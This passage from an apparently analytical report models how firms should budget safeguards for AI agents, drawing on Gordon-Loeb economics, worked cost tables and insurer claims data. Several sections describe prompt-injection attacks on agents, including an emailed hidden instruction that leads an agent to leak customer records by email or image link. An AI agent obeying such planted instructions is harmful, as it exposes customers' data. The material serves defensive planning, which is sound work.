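Lelarge also gives a reason to expect log-convexity. If safeguards work independently, each one multiplies the probability of a breach by its own factor, so a firm that buys the most cost-effective ones first will get a smaller percentage cut per dollar from later purchases. But some safeguards for agents depend on each other. Logs, for example, are useful only if they are reviewed, so a firm that has one of the two can cut the risk sharply by adding the other.

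Other breach functions break the rule. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, credits the first counterexamples to Hausken (2006), in *Returns to information security investment*. Hausken dropped the assumption of steadily diminishing returns and used other shapes, including an S-shaped curve. Willemson found counterexamples that stay within the original assumptions, starting from a function in which enough money removes the threat completely:

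S = v × (1 − z/B)^k for z below B, and S = 0 from B upwards

Suppose vL is $600,000, k is 3 and complete protection costs B = $800,000. The firm should then spend about $266,700, or 44% of expected harm. As k falls towards 2, the highest possible share rises towards 50%. Willemson shows how to adjust the end of the curve so that S never reaches zero, which satisfies Gordon and Loeb's assumptions without changing the result. Relaxing one smoothness condition on the curve allows shares close to 100%. *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a later account of the model, accepts that the rule can fail when Lelarge's conditions do not hold.

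Set-up costs are probably a more common exception. Gordon and Loeb assume that there are none, because the firm already has some security in place. If the company in the worked example must first pay $100,000 to build an isolated environment for its agent, its total spending rises to about $244,900, or 41% of expected harm. This is above the ceiling, but the company is still about $110,100 better off than if it did nothing. A firm should therefore check its figures when the cost exceeds 37% of expected harm, but not reject the safeguard for that reason.

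### Attackers who respond

The original model treats the threat as fixed, but a fraudster can try again or give up. Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, add an attacker who responds to the defender's spending. The defender spends first. The attacker then observes the remaining vulnerability, s, and chooses how many independent attempts to make. Each attempt costs c, and the attacker gains G if at least one succeeds. A rational attacker makes no attempts at all when:

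s ≤ 1 − e^(−c/G)

Ebel and Mitra call the cost of reducing vulnerability to this level the price of deterrence. In one of their examples, the defender's loss and the attacker's gain are both $100,000, each attempt costs $10,000, and the breach function is exponential with a = 0.0001. The attacker gives up once s falls to about 9.5%. If v is 0.6, reaching that level costs about $36,000, while the optimal spending in the original model is only $21,900.

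As v approaches 0.8, the cost of deterrence rises above $90,000 but is still less than the expected loss. At about 0.8 it exceeds the expected loss, and optimal spending drops to zero. The 37% rule fails here, even though the breach function is log-convex, because spending also changes how often the attacker tries.

In this model, making a weak system slightly stronger can backfire by drawing more attempts. An attacker needs few attempts against a very weak system and has little reason to attack a very strong one, so effort peaks somewhere in between.

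This matters for prompt injection because sending another email costs very little. If the cost per attempt in the same example falls from $10,000 to $100, the attacker gives up only when s is below about 0.1%. Reaching that level from v = 0.6 would cost about $125,200, which is more than the $100,000 at stake. The best choice in the model is to spend nothing on resisting the attack. A lower payment limit would be more useful because it reduces both the company's loss and the attacker's gain.

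The model fits some agent risks better than others. An agent that deletes a database by mistake does not respond to incentives. A fraudster who emails thousands of companies won't know how vulnerable each one is, but Ebel and Mitra assume that the attacker does.

### Attacks that come in clusters

Attacks often arrive in bursts, for instance after someone discovers a new weakness. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) models this with a process in which each attack temporarily raises the chance of another. In the model, a firm can adjust its spending throughout the year, and its protection loses value as technology ages. With about 60 attacks a year and an average loss of $10,000 per breach, optimal spending reduces expected losses from about $395,000 to $142,000.

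Callegaro and colleagues find that the adaptive policy has a net benefit up to 15% higher than the best constant rate of spending. The advantage is largest for a firm that starts with little protection, and shrinks to 2.6% for one already well protected. They also compare the adaptive policy with a plan that ignores clusters and sets spending in advance, but lets it vary over the year. If that plan uses the right average number of attacks, the adaptive policy is only 0.04% to 0.6% better for a firm that starts with no extra protection. If the plan assumes 27 attacks a year instead of about 61, the adaptive policy's advantage is 7.6% to 11.4%.

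Most of the 15% therefore seems to come from building up protection early in the year rather than from reacting to bursts. A company with agents is likely to benefit more from correctly estimating the average number of attacks than from predicting their timing. These percentages come from a simulation with assumed parameters, and the model assumes that breaches cost no more during a burst. If they do cost more, reacting quickly would be worth more.

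### More capable agents

Gordon and Loeb take the system as given, but a company also decides how widely to use an agent and how capable a model to run it on. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, studies these decisions together with security spending. In Choi's model, a more capable AI system does more valuable work. It can also cause more damage after a breach, because companies give it wider access to data and more authority to act. Whenever security spending is worthwhile, the best level of deployment is:

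D = q + m + 1 − 2√(kq)

Here q is the system's capability, m is how ready the organisation is to use AI, and k is the severity of breach losses. If k is greater than 1, deployment falls as capability rises until q equals k, and then increases. Choi calls this the deployment paradox. With m = 2 and healthcare's k of 2, deployment falls from 1.50 at q = 0.5 to 1.00 at q = 2, then rises to 1.68 at q = 5. In retail, where k is 0.71, deployment rises throughout.

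The best security spending per unit of deployment is √(kq) − 1. For healthcare, this rises from 1 at q = 2 to about 2.2 at q = 5. A company that upgrades its model may therefore need a larger security budget even if it uses the agent for the same tasks.

In Choi's model, the paradox depends on access growing with capability. If a company upgrades an AI model but keeps its permissions the same, the extra capability adds no breach damage. Narrow permissions should therefore become more valuable as AI models improve.

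Choi presents the numbers as illustrations, not estimates. The values of k come from IBM's 2024 figures for the average cost of a data breach by industry, which are not specific to AI. Choi reports that no existing dataset records how much authority organisations give AI systems as the systems become more capable. Choi cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey, which found that 74% of organisations give agents more privileges than they need. The finding is consistent with the model, but it doesn't show that more capable agents get more access.

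### Which inputs exist for agents

A company can know some of the inputs fairly well. The limit on a payment tool caps the direct loss from a single payment, and a test restore shows roughly how long recovery from a deletion would take. Logs show how many actions an agent takes and how many outside messages it reads. Losses to customers are harder to estimate, and a company that counts only its own losses will set L too low from society's point of view. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses because they assume the firm cares only about averages. A small company that could lose its only copy of its data should probably spend more than their formula suggests.

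The number of attacks is much less certain. Callegaro and colleagues say they lacked reliable estimates for a single organisation and chose a figure in line with a business survey. The closest available measure of v is the attack success rate in controlled tests, which are imperfect.

The breach function is the biggest guess. Willemson points out there is no reason to think either of Gordon and Loeb's functions describes a real system. The Robert H. Smith School of Business (2007), at the university where Gordon and Loeb worked, reported that tests had at least partially confirmed the model in several settings. Those tests predate today's agents, so they can't supply a value of *a* for prompt injection.

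Companies may instead apply the model separately to each part of their information, as the planning tool in *SECAdvisor* does (Franco, Omlin and colleagues, 2023). The paper's breach function comes from an estimate by two executives of a hypothetical company, and it implies that spending 0.1% of L halves the probability of a breach. With v = 0.6 and L = $1,000,000, optimal spending would be about $23,500 instead of $144,900. Franco and colleagues acknowledge that these parameters are hard to set for real companies.

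A controlled test can narrow the range, but it cannot identify the whole function. In an invented example, a $50,000 safeguard reduces an agent's vulnerability from 0.6 to 0.2 in a test, and L is again $1,000,000. Both functions can fit this result exactly. The recommended amounts for the tested agent are similar, about $97,500 with the proportional function and $117,400 with the exponential one. For another agent with v = 0.9, they are $125,000 and $310,200. The company would have to test the second agent as well, preferably at more than one level of spending.

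Even with a reliable breach function, the model gives only how much to spend. The $144,900 in the worked example could pay for reviewers, filters or an isolated environment, and the formula does not distinguish between them. Lelarge builds the breach function by finding the combination of safeguards that leaves the lowest probability of a breach at each budget, so a company that knows its true breach function has already worked out which safeguards to buy.

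## Economic theory: choosing a set of safeguards within a budget

Few companies know their true breach function, so most have to pick safeguards directly, usually with a fixed amount of money. Let S be the set of safeguards a company buys and B its budget. The coverage and harm rankings then solve two different problems:

Coverage: choose S to get the largest sum of c(i), with a total cost of at most B  
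Harm: choose S to get the largest H(none) − H(S), with a total cost of at most B

H(S) is the expected yearly harm that remains when the company has the safeguards in S. A safeguard with seven citations adds seven to the citation total, whatever other safeguards the company has. Harm reductions usually can't be summed this way, because two safeguards may stop the same incident and the company can avoid that loss only once.

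### A worked comparison

Suppose a company's agent causes $900,000 of expected harm a year without safeguards: $500,000 from prompt injection, $300,000 from the agent's own mistakes and $100,000 from misuse by staff. The company has $200,000 to spend. These figures and those in the table are invented.

| Safeguard | Citations (of 10) | Cost | Cut to injection | Cut to mistakes | Cut to misuse |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
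| Risk assessment | 10 | $60,000 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Logs | 9 | $50,000 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Pre-launch testing | 9 | $80,000 | 15% | 10% | 0% |
| Human approval | 8 | $90,000 | 30% | 40% | 0% |
| Narrow permissions | 7 | $70,000 | 60% | 50% | 0% |
| Rollback | 3 | $40,000 | 0% | 60% | 0% |

Each percentage applies to the harm that the other safeguards leave behind. Human approval leaves 70% of the injection harm and narrow permissions leave 40%, so together they leave 28%.

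A company that follows the coverage ranking buys risk assessment, logs and testing for $190,000. No other affordable set has as many citations (28), and ranking by citations per dollar leads to the same three. The remaining harm is:

Injection: $500,000 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.85 = $363,375  
Mistakes: $300,000 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 = $230,850  
Misuse: $100,000 × 0.95 × 0.90 = $85,500

The company has removed about $220,000 of expected harm. If it follows the harm ranking instead, it buys human approval, narrow permissions and rollback for exactly $200,000:

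Injection: $500,000 × 0.70 × 0.40 = $140,000  
Mistakes: $300,000 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 = $36,000  
Misuse: $100,000

This set has only 18 citations but removes $624,000 in harm, almost three times as much as the coverage set. However, it does not reduce misuse, which the coverage set cuts by 14.5%.

The example shows that the order in which safeguards are bought can matter more than the size of the budget. Buying all six would cost $390,000 and remove about $685,000 of harm. That is $190,000 more than the harm-ranked set costs, but it would remove only $61,000 more harm. The example can't show that real frameworks favour weak safeguards, because that assumption is built into the table.

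### Recalculating scores after each purchase

Used alone, narrow permissions would remove $450,000 of harm, human approval $270,000 and rollback $180,000. These figures add up to $900,000, which is all of the expected harm, even though none of the three safeguards affects misuse. If the company added them together, it would count some of the avoided losses two or three times.

To avoid this, it can buy the safeguard with the best harm score, recalculate the other scores for the harm that remains, and repeat until the money runs out:

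| Safeguard | Score at the start | After permissions | After permissions and rollback |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Narrow permissions | 6.43 | – | – |
| Rollback | 4.50 | 2.25 | – |
| Human approval | 3.00 | 1.33 | 0.93 |
| Logs | 1.80 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Pre-launch testing | 1.31 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Risk assessment | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.30 |

The order of purchases stays the same here, but the decision whether to buy human approval may change. Human approval looks well worth its $90,000 price before the company has bought any safeguards, but it removes only $84,000 of harm once permissions and rollback are in place. A company that can keep unspent money should therefore stop after those two, which remove $540,000 of harm for $110,000. It might still want human approval if some of the harm falls on customers and is missing from its own estimate.

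The price assumed for approval may also be too low. *Comparing Decision Support Approaches for Cyber Security Investment* (Fielder, Panaousis and colleagues, 2015) separates the direct cost of a control from indirect costs, such as slower work and staff bypassing the control to finish their tasks. If waiting for approval costs the company another $30,000 a year, the last score falls from 0.93 to 0.70. The paper's model also gives each control several levels of implementation. A company could, for example, require approval only for large payments, which might keep most of the benefit at a much lower cost.

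Rescoring the remaining options after each choice is an established idea in network security. *Enterprise Cyber Resiliency Against Lateral Movement* (2019) studies how splitting up user accounts can stop an intruder from moving between computers. Its method scores each connection between a user and a computer, cuts the one with the highest score, and can then rescore the rest. The paper also proves that a given cut adds less to the total score the more cuts the defender has already made.

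Buying the safeguard with the best score first can still go badly wrong when costs differ. *Revisiting Modified Greedy Algorithm for Monotone Submodular Maximization with a Knapsack Constraint* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2020) gives a counterexample with two items, restated here in dollars. A filter costs $5,000 and removes $20,000 of harm, for a score of 4. An isolated environment costs $200,000 and removes $400,000 of harm, for a score of 2. A company with $200,000 that buys the filter first cannot then afford the environment, so it removes $20,000 of harm when it could have removed $400,000.

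To fix this, the company compares the set it built step by step with the best single safeguard it can afford, and takes whichever removes more harm. Tang and colleagues prove that this always achieves at least 40.5% of the best possible result, provided that each safeguard adds no more to a larger set than to a smaller one. With six safeguards, checking all 64 combinations is easier, and confirms that the harm-ranked set above is the best. Twenty safeguards give about a million combinations, which a computer can still check quickly.

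### Safeguards that depend on each other

A safeguard is sometimes worth more once the buyer has another one. In an example from *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026), a developer uses OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, to run a booking business and answer support emails. A malicious customer emails hidden instructions to steal other customers' records. *MATRA* rates the risk at 9, the top of its scale.

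Running the agent's commands in a sandbox without network access blocks one way of sending the data out. But the agent can still email the records to the attacker, or put them in an image link that the developer's messaging app opens automatically, so the risk stays at 9. It falls to 3 only when the developer also restricts who the agent can email and removes links from its replies.

A company that scored these measures one at a time might buy none of them, because an attacker could use whichever exit remained open. It should list the three as a single option with their combined cost. Merging makes sense here because the three have little value separately, although it can distort a ranking in other cases, as the citation counts showed. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Security Control Selection* (Léveillé and Jaskolka, 2024) handles dependencies between controls by generating only the combinations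 that respect them, then choosing among those within the budget.

The sandbox may be worth more than the unchanged likelihood rating suggests. Van hamme and colleagues use expert judgment to rate likelihood on a coarse scale, and they assume that the attacker finds the easiest path. A sandbox would stop a less careful attacker who tried only the path it blocks.

### How wrong the estimates can be

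Finding the best set of safeguards is rarely the hard part. *Optimal Security Hardening over a Probabilistic Attack Graph* (Buczkowski and Hankin, 2022) uses a tool called CySecTool to find the most cost-effective set of controls for an industrial system within a given budget. *Structured but Fragile* (Malacaria and Zhang, 2026) reports that an existing solver typically takes under four minutes on a map of possible attacks with 20,000 points. But the paper also says that nobody can directly observe how effective the controls are, so the solver's answer is optimal only for the assumed effectiveness figures.

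In the worked example, the figures can be quite wrong without changing which set is better. Suppose that narrow permissions cut only 15% of injection and mistakes, instead of 60% and 50%. The harm-ranked set then removes:

$900,000 − ($500,000 × 0.70 × 0.85 + $300,000 × 0.60 × 0.85 × 0.40 + $100,000) = $441,300

This is still twice as much as the coverage set removes. If permissions did nothing, the figure would be $378,000. The company would have wasted $70,000, but its other two safeguards would still remove more harm than the whole coverage set. Permissions remain part of the best affordable set unless they cut less than about 12%, in which case logs would be a better purchase.

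A shared error is more dangerous, for instance if the company relied on vendors who all exaggerate. Even then, the two sets would remove the same amount of harm only if every effect in the harm-ranked set shrank to about 27% of its estimate while the coverage figures stayed the same.

The company may also have misjudged the threats. If misuse causes more than $580,000 of harm a year, rather than the estimated $100,000, the best set includes logs instead of human approval. The original coverage set would beat the original harm-ranked set only if misuse caused more than about $2.9 million of harm a year.

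Multiplying the remaining shares assumes that the safeguards work independently, which may be false. An attack that looks like normal work may get past both the permissions and a reviewer. If the safeguards in each set overlap as much as possible, only the strongest one counts against each kind of harm. The harm-ranked set then removes $480,000 of harm and the coverage set removes $115,000. With as little overlap as possible, the figures are $750,000 and $240,000. The harm-ranked set therefore removes more harm under any amount of overlap, although with full overlap human approval would add nothing to the other two safeguards.

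Fielder, König and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty in Cyber Security Investments*, tested this kind of sensitivity with 10 controls and 13 vulnerabilities in ordinary computer systems. They replaced each exact effectiveness value with a range of likely values, and found that uncertainty often changed which controls were best but had little effect on the final loss. On a damage scale from 0 to 100, average results with and without uncertainty differed by at most 2 points at a budget of 10 units, and by at most 1 point at budgets of 15 units or more. Several sets of controls were nearly as good as each other.

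That result is encouraging but limited, because the ranges in the study centre on the assumed value, so errors in one direction tend to cancel errors in the other. Estimates for agents could all be wrong in the same direction, or even have the wrong sign. In *NRT-Bench* (2026), which tests attacks on agents in simulated control rooms, the same guardrails lowered attack success by 16.7 percentage points with one model and raised it by 9.8 points with another.

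Some companies may ask a chatbot to choose their safeguards. When Malacaria and Zhang gave leading language models an explicit map of the attack and a budget, the models often chose sets close to the calculated optimum. But they were less reliable on complex maps, and they rated a poor set much more highly when it was labeled "optimal". A company that uses a chatbot this way should remove such labels from its options, and probably also citation counts, which could have a similar effect.

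### When the rankings agree

A company gets the same protection from the two rankings whenever both lead it to buy the same safeguards, even in a different order. This always happens when the budget covers everything on the list. It also happens when the most-cited safeguards are the ones that remove the most harm for their cost, which is possible if framework authors choose well and costs are similar.

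Whether the two rankings agree also depends on the deployment. Suppose the company runs a second agent that reads almost nothing from outside but handles sensitive staff requests. Its expected harm is $50,000 from injection, $30,000 from mistakes and $600,000 from misuse. If the safeguards' costs and effects stay the same, logs now have the best score, at 1.36, and no other safeguard scores above 1. The set that removes the most harm within the $200,000 budget is logs, risk assessment and narrow permissions, which cost $180,000 and include two of the three safeguards in the coverage set. The best set to buy therefore differs between the two agents even though the citation counts are the same. Reid and colleagues decline to prescribe a fixed set of controls because of differences like this.

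*A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (2026) supports concentrating money where the risk is highest. In its model of attacks on language models, extra defensive capacity brings diminishing returns. It concludes that defenders should focus on high-risk clusters and defences that generalise, rather than cover everything evenly. This conclusion holds when protection against one type of attack gives only limited protection against others.

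Citation counts become a reasonable fallback when a company's own estimates are little better than guesses. Suppose that the company has two figures for a safeguard's harm score: its own estimate, and a prediction based on the safeguard's citation count. If both have normally distributed errors that are independent and average zero, the best weight on its own estimate is:

w = t² / (t² + s²)

Here t is the typical error of the prediction from citations, and s is the typical error of the company's own estimate. If t and s are equal, the prediction and the estimate each get half the weight. If s is three times t, the company's estimate gets 10%.

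Nobody has measured t for agent safeguards. A company can use citations to predict how well a safeguard works only if it has some reason to think that frequently cited safeguards work better. Citation counts are therefore most useful for a new type of agent with no incident history and no relevant tests, or to choose between safeguards with similar harm scores. Once the company has good evidence that one safeguard removes several times as much harm per dollar as another, a difference of two or three citations should matter very little.

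### Expected loss in decisions about agents

Several recent papers build estimates of loss or control effectiveness into the management of agents. *Belief at Risk*, whose before-and-after estimate of effectiveness appeared earlier, combines several categories of risk as follows:

Residual risk = sum of (1 − effectiveness) × weight × risk before controls

Each category's weight is its share of past losses. This is practical, but it gives no weight to a threat that has not yet cost the company anything, which is a serious weakness for new kinds of agent. If a company already measures the risk in dollars, using these weights also counts the size of losses twice.

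*Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* uses a stricter test in its refund example, where the company accepts at most $300,000 of expected loss a year. It compares several ways of controlling an agent that handles 1,644 cases a day. Automated checks that send suspicious cases to a person have the highest net value, about $2.0 million, but leave $333,033 of expected loss, which fails the test. Cutting the volume to 1,400 cases a day reduces the expected loss to $283,605, which passes, but also reduces net value to about $1.7 million.

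The paper also credits a control based on measured results rather than its designers' hopes. A company has to plant unsafe cases in live work at the proposed scale and count how many the control catches. If it catches all 29 of 29 planted cases, the company can be 95% confident that it stops at least 90% of such cases. Showing that it stops at least 95%, with the same confidence, requires catching 59 out of 59. That is a modest amount of testing for a safeguard that might cost $90,000 a year, but it doesn't measure how well the control stops attacks unlike the planted ones.

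Other methods make the calculation while the agent is working. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) proposes charging each action for the loss that would remain after attempts to undo the action. Counting actions would not be enough, because it would give a cancelled draft order the same weight as a signed long-term contract.

In Mohammadi's simulation, 50 purchasing agents may each place orders of up to $50,000, while their company tolerates $250,000 of total exposure. A price alert prompts many of them to buy at once. Every order passes its individual check, and exposure reaches 2.4 times the limit on average. With 1,000 agents, it reaches 48 times the limit. A shared account that blocks further orders once charges reach the limit keeps exposure within it in all 300 runs. This method can still fail if someone misclassifies an order, or if losses that it treats as independent happen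 together.

*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) tracks a different kind of accumulated risk. It enforces limits in the user's request, such as $200 per transfer, and learns from past harmless runs how many tool calls and how much text a task normally needs. If the agent exceeds a level that 95% of those runs stayed within, the system holds the action and asks the agent to reconsider. On the hardest of four sets of tests, attack success fell from 38.7% to 16.5%, a relative cut of 57%. This makes the 60% assumed for narrow permissions in the worked example look plausible, though RATION is a different safeguard. Its learned thresholds measure activity rather than dollars, so one very expensive action could pass if the user had set no spending limit.

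### What a certificate is worth

A firm may gain from the coverage set in ways unrelated to preventing harm, since frequently cited safeguards could help it earn a certificate, win a customer or avoid a fine. Huwyler (2025) argues in *The Risk-Adjusted Intelligence Dividend* that companies should include regulatory penalties when they calculate the return on an AI investment. Under the EU AI Act, fines for breaking the rules on high-risk systems can reach €15 million or 3% of turnover.

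Suppose that only the coverage set earns the certificate, and that the firm bears all of the harm its agent causes. The harm-ranked set removes $403,725 more harm and costs $10,000 more, so the certificate has to be worth at least:

$403,725 − $10,000 = $393,725

If the certificate is worth more than about $394,000 a year to the firm, the firm's private interest favours the coverage set. Removing a 4% yearly chance of a $10 million fine would be enough. But expected harm would be about $404,000 higher than with the other set.

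The firm's gain is not necessarily a gain for society. If the certificate moves a contract from one equally capable supplier to another, the winner's gain is mostly the loser's loss. A fine moves money from the firm to the state. A certificate has social value when it gives customers accurate information about safety, which depends on whether the certified safeguards work. Studies of compliance suggest that some firms adopt such safeguards mainly for appearance.

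The threshold is lower when other people bear part of the harm. If customers bear half of it, the firm gives up only about $202,000 of its own protection by choosing the coverage set, and a certificate worth $192,000 is enough to make the firm choose it. Fielder and colleagues' 2015 model also leaves out the benefits of one organisation's security to others. A firm that used the model without adjustment would spend too little on safeguards that mainly protect outsiders.

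Much of this conflict comes from the fixed budget. A firm that expects to gain $394,000 from a certificate could buy the coverage set and then spend another $110,000 on narrow permissions and rollback. It would keep the certificate and remove about $623,000 of harm, almost as much as the harm-ranked set. The extra purchase covers its cost if the firm bears at least 27% of the harm. Below that share, the firm would probably buy the extra safeguards only if a legal duty, a contract or an insurer required it.

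### A mandatory minimum, then harm

An organisation can't skip a legally required safeguard just because it scores low on harm reduction. The sensible rule is to buy the mandatory safeguards first, recalculate the remaining harm, and rank the other safeguards by how much they would reduce it. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* follows a similar principle, since passing its expected-loss test never exempts a company from mandatory controls.

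If logs are mandatory in the worked example, the company spends $50,000 on them and then adds narrow permissions and rollback. The three safeguards cost $160,000 and remove $576,000 of harm. They remove $48,000 less harm than the best unrestricted set but also cost $40,000 less, so the requirement costs the company only $8,000 overall. The logs also provide some protection against misuse, which the unrestricted set lacks.

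There is a good case for including logs even where the law doesn't require them. Other controls depend on logs, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an organisation that can't reconstruct what its agents did can't know what its safeguards are worth. The 10% cuts in the table don't include this benefit. Data from logs bought this year can also replace some of the guesses in next year's ranking.

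The minimum should stay short, however. If it includes risk assessment as well as logs, the company has $90,000 left and should spend $70,000 of it on narrow permissions. It then removes about $515,000 of harm for $180,000. If testing is also mandatory, only $10,000 remains, and the company ends up with the coverage set, which removes $220,000 of harm.

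## Loss data from firms: which security controls go with fewer incidents

The last worked example used invented figures for how much each safeguard reduces harm. In ordinary cybersecurity, researchers can estimate some of these effects from real losses by comparing firms that have a control with firms that don't. Insurers and brokers hold much of the data because they see both firms' claims and the security questionnaires they fill in.

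### The Woods and Seymour review

Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy*, collected 18 studies of this kind, 11 from industry and 7 from academia. To qualify, a study had to use data from real systems facing real attackers and relate security controls, procedures or technologies to an outcome that matters to the whole organisation, such as an insurance claim. A test of whether antivirus software recognises a particular virus would not qualify. They discarded studies from before 2017 because threats have changed since then, notably with the spread of ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment.

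Field data are useful because hypothetical tests can make controls look too good. In one study of Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme, researchers sampled 200 known software weaknesses and found that 137 might affect four imaginary firms. The scheme's controls fully or partly dealt with 98.5% of those. But the researchers assumed that firms install patches promptly, and they picked the weaknesses at random, while real attackers pick the ones that suit them. The 98.5% therefore measures threat coverage and is a poor guide to how many attacks the scheme would stop.

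Woods and Seymour extracted 128 variables from the 18 studies, along with a number for each variable's relationship to incidents. The studies measured things too differently for these numbers to be compared directly, so the review looks for controls that consistently ranked near the top within each study.

Reducing the attack surface, the parts of a firm's systems that attackers can reach, came first. Firms do this, for example, by closing unused network ports or replacing weak default settings with secure ones (hardening). Applying security patches quickly came second. In 2023 data from Coalition, a cyber insurer, firms with one unresolved critical vulnerability were 33% more likely to file a claim. Firms running software its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times more likely to file one.

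A lot of the risk depends on things that safeguards can't change. One of the 18 studies looked at web hosting companies. The number of addresses and domains a company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of its network, and dozens of security indicators together explained only another 3%. In a comparison that ignores size, a firm can easily look well protected just because it is small.

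### Marsh's ranking of controls

The most useful single ranking in the review comes from a large insurance broker. For Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, analysts matched firms' answers to a security questionnaire with US claims from November 2020 to November 2021. They calculated a "signal strength" for each control:

signal strength = probability of a claim without the control / probability of a claim with it

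A score of 2 means that firms without the control were twice as likely to have a claim. The analysts also counted reported incidents that caused no insured loss. The third column below uses each score to show how much the control would reduce claims if it alone caused the difference.

| Control | Signal strength | Implied fall in claims | Firms that have it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hardening | 5.58 | 82% | 96% |
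| Privileged access management | 2.92 | 66% | 35% |
| Endpoint monitoring | 2.23 | 55% | 82% |
| Patching high-severity flaws within 7 days | 2.19 | 54% | 24% |
| Training | 1.76 | 43% | 89% |
| Email filtering | 1.56 | 36% | 75% |
| Multi-factor authentication | 1.44 | 31% | not given |

Privileged access management here means controlling who has administrator rights on staff computers. Endpoint monitoring means watching laptops and other devices for signs of an attack.

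Hardening has by far the highest score, 5.58, but only 4% of firms lacked it, so the comparison group is tiny. If, for example, the sample had 1,000 firms and 2% of those with hardening had a claim, the 40 firms without it would have had four or five claims, and one claim more or less would move the score by 1.25. Hardening may well deserve first place, since other studies in the review had similar findings, but its exact score is unreliable.

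Most firms would gain more from adding controls further down the table, such as faster patching. Hardening brings no further benefit to firms that already have it, whereas about three-quarters of firms did not aim to patch high-severity flaws within a week.

Firms that aimed to patch *critical* flaws within a week scored only 1.57, compared with 2.19 for high-severity flaws, even though critical flaws are more dangerous. This is likely because high-severity flaws are more numerous and less urgent, so patching them that quickly takes an unusually well-run IT department, which probably prevents claims in other ways too. Some of the 2.19 would then be due to the department's general competence rather than the patches.

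None of these scores includes cost. Coalition's 2025 data, in Help Net Security's *Backup strategies are working, and ransomware gangs are responding with data theft* (2026), show 1.54 claims per 100 policyholders and an average loss of $116,000. If Marsh's 2.92 for privileged access management held for those policyholders, and 35% of them had it, the claim rates would be about 2.0% without the control and 0.7% with it. The difference is worth:

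(0.0200 − 0.0068) × $116,000 = about $1,500 a year

The control ranks second in the table, but its harm score would be only about 0.3 for a firm that paid $5,000 a year for it. This score combines data from two companies, and Marsh's clients are probably larger and have more to lose. Claims data also leave out uninsured losses. Still, a small firm can't tell from a high signal strength whether a control is worth buying.

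### Multi-factor authentication

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from an app, as well as a password. There does not seem to be a full count of the frameworks that cite it, but it ranks high in smaller tallies. *Applying a Practical, Evidence-Based Approach to Cybersecurity Controls*, from CACR at Indiana University, scored safeguards by how many of three vetted sources supported them. Three of the twelve safeguards in its top group are forms of MFA. In 2021, the consulting firm Kroll listed MFA first among ten controls, based partly on more than 40 insurance questionnaires.

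The Indiana list is a small coverage ranking, although the researchers chose its sources for their evidence. It includes secure configuration, which is close to hardening, but not software patching, the second most effective measure in Woods and Seymour's review. When the Indiana researchers applied the same method to six sources on industrial systems, the resulting list included monthly patching. So even a careful count can miss an important control if it uses only a few sources.

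#### Accounts and organisations

*How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence for MFA, using data on business accounts at Microsoft over five months in 2022. Specialists reviewed accounts with suspicious activity, and the researchers used a random sample to scale the results up to all accounts. They estimated that attackers broke into 1.0071% of accounts without MFA and 0.0079% of accounts with it, a 99.2% reduction.

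People who turn on MFA may be more careful, which would exaggerate this figure. A second test avoids most of that problem by looking only at 7,861 accounts with MFA where attackers had tried a leaked password. MFA stopped 98.6% of those attempts. Codes sent by text message failed 1.66% of the time, compared with just under 1% for Microsoft's app. All six researchers worked at Microsoft, so the comparison between its app and text messages deserves more caution than the overall result.

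In Marsh's data, MFA has a signal strength of 1.44, the lowest of the eleven controls that Woods and Seymour compare. Marsh published scores for only its top ten questions plus MFA, so other controls may have scored lower. The 1.44 applies to firms that said they required MFA for remote access, administrator accounts and their most sensitive data. Separately, the three requirements scored 1.25, 0.85 and 0.84. A score of 0.85 means that firms with MFA on administrator accounts were about 18% *more* likely to have a claim.

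#### Why the results differ

Uneven rollout could explain much of the gap, because an attacker may need only one unprotected account to get into a firm. The following table applies Microsoft's estimates to an imaginary firm with 500 accounts, where break-ins are independent.

| Accounts with MFA | Chance of at least one break-in over five months |
|---:|---:|
| 0% | 99.4% |
| 80% | 64.8% |
| 95% | 25.2% |
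| 100% | 3.9% |

With MFA on 80% of accounts, the firm is only about 1.5 times less likely to suffer a break-in than with none, even though MFA works almost perfectly on the accounts that have it. That is close to Marsh's 1.44, but the match is partly luck because a break-in is not the same as an insurance claim. The explanation also requires that firms in Marsh's top group, which said they had all three requirements, left some accounts out or didn't enforce their own policy. Claims findings published by NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, make this plausible. Attackers routinely get past weak MFA, especially where text-message codes or older login methods still work.

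MFA also blocks only one way in. In Coalition's 2025 data, 27% of ransomware incidents started with stolen credentials and 38% with exploited software flaws. If MFA stopped 99% of the credential attacks and nothing else, ransomware claims would fall by about 27%, for a signal strength of roughly 1.4. The effect for a firm without MFA is probably larger, because many of Coalition's policyholders presumably have it already, which lowers the share of attacks that start with stolen credentials.

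Differences between attackers may also matter. Meyer and colleagues cite a Google study in which login challenges and MFA stopped all automated attacks but only 76% of targeted ones. Woods and Seymour suggest that Marsh's clients are large organisations that attract more skilled criminals. But a control that stops 76% of attacks should still score about 4, so differences between attackers can't be the full explanation.

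Confounding, where another difference between the firms affects the result, could raise or lower the score. Woods and Seymour cite a study in which 69% of ransomware victims with MFA paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. MFA doesn't help a firm restore its files, so the firms with MFA were probably better prepared in general. That kind of confounding makes MFA look more effective than it is, so it can't explain a low score.

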